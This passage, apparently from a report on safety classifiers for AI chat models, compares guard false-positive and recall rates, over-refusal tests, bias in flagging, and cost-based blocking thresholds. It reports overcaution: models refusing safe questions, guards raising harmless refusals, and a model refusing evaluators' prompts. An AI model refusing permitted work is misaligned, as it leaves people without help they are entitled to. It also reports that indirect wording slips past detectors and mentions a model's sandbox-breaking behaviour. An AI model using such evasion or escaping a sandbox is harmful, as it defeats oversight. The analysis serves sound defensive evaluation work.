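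The same guards score very differently on other test sets. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 46.8% in Harsh and colleagues' test but averaged 82.5% over the five prompt sets that Zaratiana and colleagues used. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new chip that also compares guards, reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 flags less than Qwen3Guard in both tests. Gpt-oss-safeguard has a fairly high false-positive rate in *Exstill* but one of the lowest in the other test, perhaps because its verdicts depend on the policy testers write for it.

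F1 scores also change with the share of harmful prompts, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would get an F1 of about 0.92 on a set with 44% harmful prompts, but 0.70 on one with 7%. Those are roughly the shares in XSTest and ToxicChat, two of the three sets in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The company tests AI models and produced this benchmark together with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards. The benchmark's main score is an average F1 over the three sets, but it also reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, which are more useful to an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless.

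### Requests the model would have refused anyway

Recall counts every flag on a harmful prompt equally, even if the model would have refused the prompt anyway. To separate the prompts a model refuses from those it answers, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests to Gemma 4, eight times each, and recorded whether it complied at least once. Each request had three versions with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Gemma complied with 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones.

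Karne then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. The table shows the results for the indirect versions.

| Detector | AUC | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
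| Linear probe on Gemma | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |

All six detectors did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, where a flag would have made a difference. The gap was wide for the probes, probably because they use Gemma's own activations. When indirect wording weakens the signs of harm in those activations, Gemma is less likely to refuse and the probe's score falls.

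The attention probe's high AUC of 0.92 hides this problem, partly because it also counts the harmful requests that Gemma refuses. Adding detectors didn't solve it either. When two detectors were paired so that either one could flag a request, no pair beat the best single detector at a total false-positive rate of 1%.

Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them when they were phrased more softly. Two model graders agreed that 86% of these requests had led to at least one harmful answer. The remaining 14% may include requests that were reasonable to answer.

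Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer prompts they call harmful, which suggests that a separate check adds a lot. Karne's result seems to conflict with this. One difference is that Mariaccia and colleagues put no limit on false alarms when they asked for the models' verdicts. A separate check probably adds less when the operator can tolerate few false alarms.

Training on both harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness raised Qwen3Guard's recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%. To reduce false alarms, Karne also added harmless prompts that sound alarming from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. This eliminated the improvement on other test sets, because the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was harmless. Training a guard to do well on an over-refusal test may therefore make it miss more harmful requests.

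### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of over-refusal, has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, and others ask about video games, definitions, history or the private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing a few words in the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. A model that answers everything does perfectly on the safe questions but fails the unsafe ones.

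People graded the answers as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without its standard system prompt, it fully refused 14%. Adding a system prompt with safety instructions to a small Mistral model raised its full refusals of safe questions from under 1% to 9.6%, but also made it safer on the unsafe questions.

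GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe questions, mostly those about the private details of fictional characters. It refused 52% of these and none in seven of the other nine types. Each type has 25 questions, so a single answer changes its refusal rate by four percentage points. The test is therefore better at showing which types of question a model wrongly refuses than at measuring how often it does so.

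Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from one another. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes one set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which a model should answer, and another of toxic prompts, which it should refuse. The released results cover 26 models with 150 prompts from each set, and a program identifies refusals by looking for typical phrases. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but it can mistake an answer that apologises and then helps for a refusal, and it can miss an evasive answer that contains none of the phrases.

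Newer models make refusals harder to count. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training change, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, in which the model is trained to be as helpful as it can within safety limits instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework might be planning a display or building a bomb, so the model might give general advice but leave out the figure. A yes-or-no count of refusals would record this response as either a success or a failure, though the user got part of what they wanted.

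Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces the newest of these tests, the Safety Index, which combines five tests, including a version of OR-Bench. Each model gets a refusal rate on harmful requests and a compliance rate on harmless requests about the same types of harm. The index averages the two rates, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted twice as much (an invented weight) in a simple weighted average, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only 70% of the harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 85% of the harmful requests and answered every harmless one would also score 90. An ordinary user would notice a large difference between these two models, so the separate rates matter more to that user than the index.

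The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as data privacy, where the right answer depends on context. Its makers chose this scope as a starting point. It makes the labels less ambiguous but largely excludes dual-use requests. Test conditions also differ between models, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, and runs open models without any safety classifier.

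Rates on deliberately difficult prompts are much higher than users encounter in general, as Beam's results on sensitive and ordinary requests showed.

A guard can also make an agent refuse legitimate tasks more often. *SafeHarbor* (2026) reports how often three models refused tasks with and without its guard.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, without → with guard | Harmless tasks refused, without → with guard |
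|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.3% → 84.9% | 2.8% → 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% → 84.1% | 18.7% → 14.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8% → 94.3% | 1.1% → 17.6% |

Qwen3-32B gained the most in safety and lost the most in usefulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in both, perhaps because the guard's guidance led an overcautious model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused. A guard's effect on usefulness therefore depends on the model behind it, and an operator can't infer it from the guard's own false-positive rate.

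### Who is wrongly flagged

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 5% of harmless conversations come from nurses, and a detector flags 10% of those but only 0.74% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 1.2%, but a nurse's harmless conversation is more than 13 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else's.

The clearest measured difference is by subject. Google's windowed probe, for example, flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary prompts. Evidence about particular professions is weaker. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that the guard Granite Guardian flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless texts and that the developer's own classifier flagged 47.4%. The paper treats this as a warning for banks and other financial firms, but the texts come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers about many kinds of harm. A harmful question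 with a safe answer can count as harmless there, so some flags may have been reasonable responses to the question. Neither percentage measures how often a bank's customers would be blocked.

Researchers have tested detectors less for users who write in languages other than English. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and found that safety tests are still designed largely for English and other well-resourced languages. Harsh and colleagues' comparison, for example, is entirely in English. In *Exstill*, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's larger guard in English, and the gap was wider in the other five languages. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, the wider gap could mean that the guard blocks speakers of those languages more often or that it misses more harmful messages.

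How people describe themselves can also affect the score. In an example from Hu, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B flagged a harmless statement that someone made about themselves, while OLMo 2 passed a statement that excluded a group but contained no slur. A detector that reacts to the mention of a group rather than to what is said about it will make both mistakes. Members of the groups that the rule is meant to protect are then the most exposed to false alarms.

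*Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems for detecting hate speech, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API, and found that the classification of identical text depended largely on the choice of system. Lelkes told the Annenberg School for Communication that technology companies decide what speech is permissible "without any consistent standard". Some variation is legitimate, since operators have different rules. Disagreement between systems applying the same rule is harder to defend, because users can't know in advance which wording is acceptable.

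None of this gives a false-positive rate for a particular dialect or profession. An operator could measure the rate for dialects by collecting harmless prompts that mean the same thing in several dialects, running them at its live threshold and comparing the share flagged. It would need many prompts, because at a rate of about 1%, 500 prompts per dialect would produce only about five flags for each dialect, too few to distinguish 1% from 1.5%.

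### What distorts the test results

A detector's measured error rate can't be more reliable than the labels used to measure it. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items under each source's own policy. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.89 and 0.87. When half the items are harmful, a kappa of 0.89 means the two sets of labels match on about 94.5% of items. If the new labels were correct, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong on about 5.5% of the original items. Labels of this quality are good enough to distinguish a good detector from a bad one, but not to determine whether a false-positive rate is 0.1% or 1%.

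Researchers can get cleaner labels by dropping disputed cases. Mariaccia and colleagues required reviewers to agree on every borderline and harmful prompt, and left the borderline ones out of the BELLS score. The resulting error rates are for easy cases, but real users also send prompts that reviewers would disagree about.

Public test prompts can enter a detector's training data, and the detector may then recognise them without having learned the general rule. If it has memorised 30% of the harmful prompts in a test and would catch 60% of new ones, its measured recall is 72%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its prompts private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The BELLS team also releases only examples. When prompts are private, outsiders can't check the labels and have to trust whoever runs the test. *Semalith* instead compared digital fingerprints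 of the public test texts with those of its training data. This method finds exact copies but would miss a lightly edited version, because changing one character produces a new fingerprint.

Test sets with many obvious warning words make detectors look better than they are, as Golchin and Wetter found for chat models. The five guards with the highest recall in Harsh and colleagues' study caught 99% to 100% of the HarmBench prompts. Karne tested blunt and indirect versions of requests with the same aim, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but 15% of the indirect ones. Test sets can also hide false alarms. If none of the harmless prompts mention weapons or drugs, a detector that reacts only to such words gets a false-positive rate of zero, even though it would flag a pharmacist's legitimate questions about drugs.

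A language model that supplies the labels can make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose that a judge and a detector built on the same model are wrong about the same 5% of prompts and right about the rest. The detector's measured accuracy is then 100%, although its true accuracy is 95%. This effect could have inflated GPT-4's score in BELLS. In Hu's check, the two relabelling models agreed with each other more closely (0.92) than with the original labels. Some of the original labels may be wrong, or the two models may make similar mistakes, and only careful human review could tell which explanation is right.

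MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists sources of uncertainty that include errors by the evaluator model, the choice of prompts, and variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. It also states that its prompts are artificial single messages and don't come from real malicious or vulnerable users.

Several of the best figures come from developers who tested their own products. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, the developer's two prompt guards have the highest averages among the open guards compared. In *Exstill*, the developer's larger guard has less than half the false-positive rate of the rival that detects harm equally well. Both results may be accurate, but a developer chooses the test sets and can adjust its own guard's threshold to suit them, while rival guards usually run at their default settings.

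## What should an operator do with a score?

If a score is well calibrated, one in five prompts that score 0.2 is harmful. Whether to block those prompts depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless prompt and C_fn the cost of answering a harmful one. For a prompt that is harmful with probability p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and answering has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to:

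p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If blocking an honest user does 1 unit of harm and answering a request for an insulting joke does 2, the threshold for blocking is 1/3. If answering a request that helps someone build a biological weapon does 100,000 units of harm, the threshold is about 0.001%.

Neither threshold works for both harms. With the threshold at 1/3, the operator would answer a request that had a 10% chance of helping with a weapon, accepting an expected loss of 10,000 units to avoid one of 0.9. With the threshold at 0.001%, the operator would refuse almost every joke.

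A single score for "harmful" isn't enough, because 0.05 could mean a 5% chance of an insult or a 5% chance of help with a weapon. With a separate probability for each type of harm, the operator can multiply each one by that harm's severity and add the results to get the expected harm of answering. If an insult counts as 2 units of harm and help with a weapon counts as 100,000, a prompt with a 20% chance of the first and a 0.01% chance of the second has an expected harm of 0.4 + 10 = 10.4 units, nearly all of it from the weapon risk.

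The rule is harder to apply to the gravest harms. Nobody can measure precisely how much harm a weapon would do, and a tenfold error in the estimate moves a very low threshold about tenfold. Calibration is also hard to check at that level, since only one in 100,000 prompts with a score of 0.001% should be harmful. In practice an operator may block a whole subject instead. Anthropic justified its initial block on nearly all biology queries by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. It says the alternative was to delay Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

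### Setting a threshold to meet an error limit

An operator that can't agree on costs can set a limit on one kind of error instead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, test a simple way to do this. Their monitor scores a conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator needs labelled conversations that it kept out of training. If a threshold flags k of n harmless conversations, it meets a false-positive limit ε when:

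(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The operator then picks the most sensitive threshold that qualifies. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 conversations, even a threshold that flags none fails the test, so the operator has too little data to promise 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless conversations.

This guarantee holds on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a rate above 1%. A stricter version keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen probability. If that probability is 95%, the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use would allow three flags among the 999 conversations instead of nine, and the higher threshold would miss more harm. Both versions count false alarms per conversation, so they already allow for the extra chances of error in a long conversation.

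Limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches much. Schirmer and colleagues applied such a limit to Llama Guard's scores on conversations in which testers attacked a model. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another data set, with a detector trained for that task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful cases. An operator can limit misses instead, but must then accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

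The guarantee also assumes that live traffic resembles the labelled examples. Google's windowed probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions. If security questions make up 2% of harmless traffic, the overall rate is 0.82%, which meets a 1% limit. If a new coding product raises their share to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.9% with the same probe and threshold.

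A limit on misses is even more fragile, since people who want forbidden answers can change their wording once a detector stops them. It is also harder to recheck. An operator can recheck false alarms with a fresh random sample of traffic, because nearly all of it will be harmless. Rechecking misses takes recent harmful examples, including some that the detector missed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests how well a threshold transfers by fixing it for a low false-positive rate and then auditing it, unchanged, on other data. It also cites earlier work in which monitors that ranked cases well still didn't give useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

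### Responses milder than a block

The cost rule changes when the operator has more than two options. Suppose a miss costs 100 units and a block costs an honest user 1. A limited answer costs an honest user only 0.2 and prevents 80% of the harm. Comparing expected costs gives two thresholds:

- below 0.25%, answer in full
- from 0.25% to 3.8%, give the limited answer
- above 3.8%, block

If the operator could only answer or block, the threshold would be about 1%. The limited answer therefore adds some protection against prompts that would otherwise get a full answer, and it keeps some honest users from being blocked.

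Responses also differ in which mistakes the operator can still correct afterwards.

| Response | If the sender is honest | If the sender means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | There is no refusal to reverse, but the sender loses some privacy | The answer is already out, and a later review can only prevent the next one |
| Ask about purpose | A short explanation can reverse the error | A lie may get the full answer |
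| Limited answer | The sender can add detail and ask again | The operator keeps back the missing details but can't recall the rest |
| Send to a stronger check | The second check can clear the prompt after a short delay | It can stop what the first check flagged but never sees what the first check passed |
| Hold for human review | A reviewer can release the answer, perhaps too late to be useful | A reviewer can stop the answer before it goes out |
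| Restrict the account | An appeal can restore access but not lost time | It stops further requests from that account but can't undo earlier answers |

An operator can't take back an answer once someone has read it, but most false alarms can be at least partly reversed. That is a reason to treat false alarms as less serious than misses, but only if the operator offers a way to reverse them.

Asking users about their purpose works best when the reply changes how the model helps. Someone who says they are scanning their own server can get instructions specific to that server, which are less useful against anyone else's. If any plausible reply gets the same full answer, asking mostly helps people who lie well.

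The man looking for his former partner shows why the operator should also consider how much harm its response would prevent. Under the odds assumed earlier, a person who asks all four of his questions has about a 6% chance of being a stalker, or odds of 1 to 16. Blocking the last request is therefore worthwhile if helping a stalker does more than 16 times as much damage as refusing an honest person, and it seems easy to accept that it does. But the last request is for help wording a friendly note, which he can write himself. If refusing it prevents the harm in only one case in ten, the damage would have to be more than 160 times as great for blocking to be worthwhile.

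### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Anthropic mostly uses a limited response, in which a weaker model answers a flagged request to Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas that trigger the switch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. At launch in June 2026, the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

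The average is a poor guide to the effect on people whose work is close to a blocked subject. When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a suspension, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic said would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on the company's software engineering test fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%, while its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, scored 45.3%. If the tasks that were switched to Opus 4.8 scored about as well as that model usually does, roughly half of all tasks must have been switched. This estimate is crude because switching partway through a task may lower the score more or less than starting with the weaker model.

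Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. Its August update to the biology classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing in November, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. A lower block count could also mean that the classifiers miss more, but Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

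Professionals who need help with the blocked subjects can apply for a different version of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the cyber programme has three tiers of access, and approved security teams get classifiers that block less. Anthropic acknowledges that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

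The cost rule supports this split. Suppose that 1% of the public who ask the port-scanning question are malicious, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for blocking is then about 0.1%, so the operator should block the question. If vetting reduces the malicious share to 0.01%, that share falls below the same threshold, and the operator should answer the same question.

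OpenAI vets individuals as well as organisations. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* requires individuals to have a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, presumably because anyone who stole an account would gain its access. Existing members had to meet these conditions by October 1, 2026. Individuals may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

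OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorised tests. A separate, invitation-only programme covers more permissive models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the wider policy as precautionary, with expanded protections and enforcement for everyone else. Enforcement can include an account ban.

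Vetting leaves out people with a good reason but no suitable employer or programme. For example, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Records for appeals and audits

The record of a block should include everything the detector scored, including any files and earlier messages, so that a reviewer can reconsider the decision. It should also contain the score, the threshold, the action taken, and the versions of the detector and the rules. Without the versions, the operator can't reproduce the decision, since a classifier that has been updated since then may pass the same text. An audit also needs a random sample of unflagged traffic, because a log of flags doesn't include the violations the detector missed.

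Anthropic keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, which limits the time for this work. It then deletes the data automatically, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If a user appeals in the sixth week, Anthropic may still have the flagged exchange but not the harmless conversations around it. Reviewers can't alter the log of who has read the data or keep their own access out of it. Anthropic also uses the stored data to find and reduce false positives, so retention can benefit people whom the classifiers wrongly stop.

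Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Employees who want to challenge a flag would then need their employer's help, because the employer has both the text and the alert.

Under OpenAI's zero data retention, an appeal depends on the customer's copy of the text. An operator could make such appeals possible by storing the score, the versions and a digital fingerprint of the text. The customer would submit their copy, and a matching fingerprint would prove that the detector had scored that same text.

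The law can override a promise to store nothing. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and The Next Web reports that the company keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting even for customers with zero data retention. But Anthropic's 30-day period is the company's own policy, which it can shorten or waive, as it has for some customers.

### Automatic action or human review

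Automatic action can stop an answer before anyone reads it, costs little per prompt, and doesn't require an employee to see the conversation. Human review is slow, but Anthropic says it still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false positives. For customers that hold their own records, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the alert queue as "now yours to staff".

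Anthropic's announcement doesn't estimate how many alerts a customer will get or how many reviewers they will need, but the earlier example of 100,000 conversations gives a rough idea. The detector flagged 1,290 of them, and 91 of those were attacks. If each review took five minutes, the whole queue would take about 108 hours, or more than 13 eight-hour days for one reviewer. A team that could review only 200 flags would leave most of the queue unread, so the number of attacks it found would depend heavily on which flags it read first.

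The best order for reviewing prompts depends on what the system does automatically. If it only records flags, reviewers should start with the prompts that have the highest expected harm. If it blocks everything above a threshold, they can usually do more good by reviewing prompts close to that threshold. Suppose again that a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 100, which puts the threshold at about a 1% probability of harm. At 90%, the system blocks the prompt, and a perfect reviewer would prevent only 0.1 units of loss on average by releasing the harmless ones. Near 1%, the reviewer would prevent about 1 unit on average, whether the system blocks or answers.

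Restricting an account needs a higher threshold than blocking a prompt, because a mistake harms an honest user much more. If a wrongful ban does 200 units of harm and a correct ban prevents 100, a ban is worthwhile only above a probability of 67%, while blocking a single prompt is worthwhile above 1%. In the example of 100,000 conversations, banning accounts after one flag would mostly remove honest users, so the operator should have a person review the case, or wait for much stronger evidence, before closing an account.
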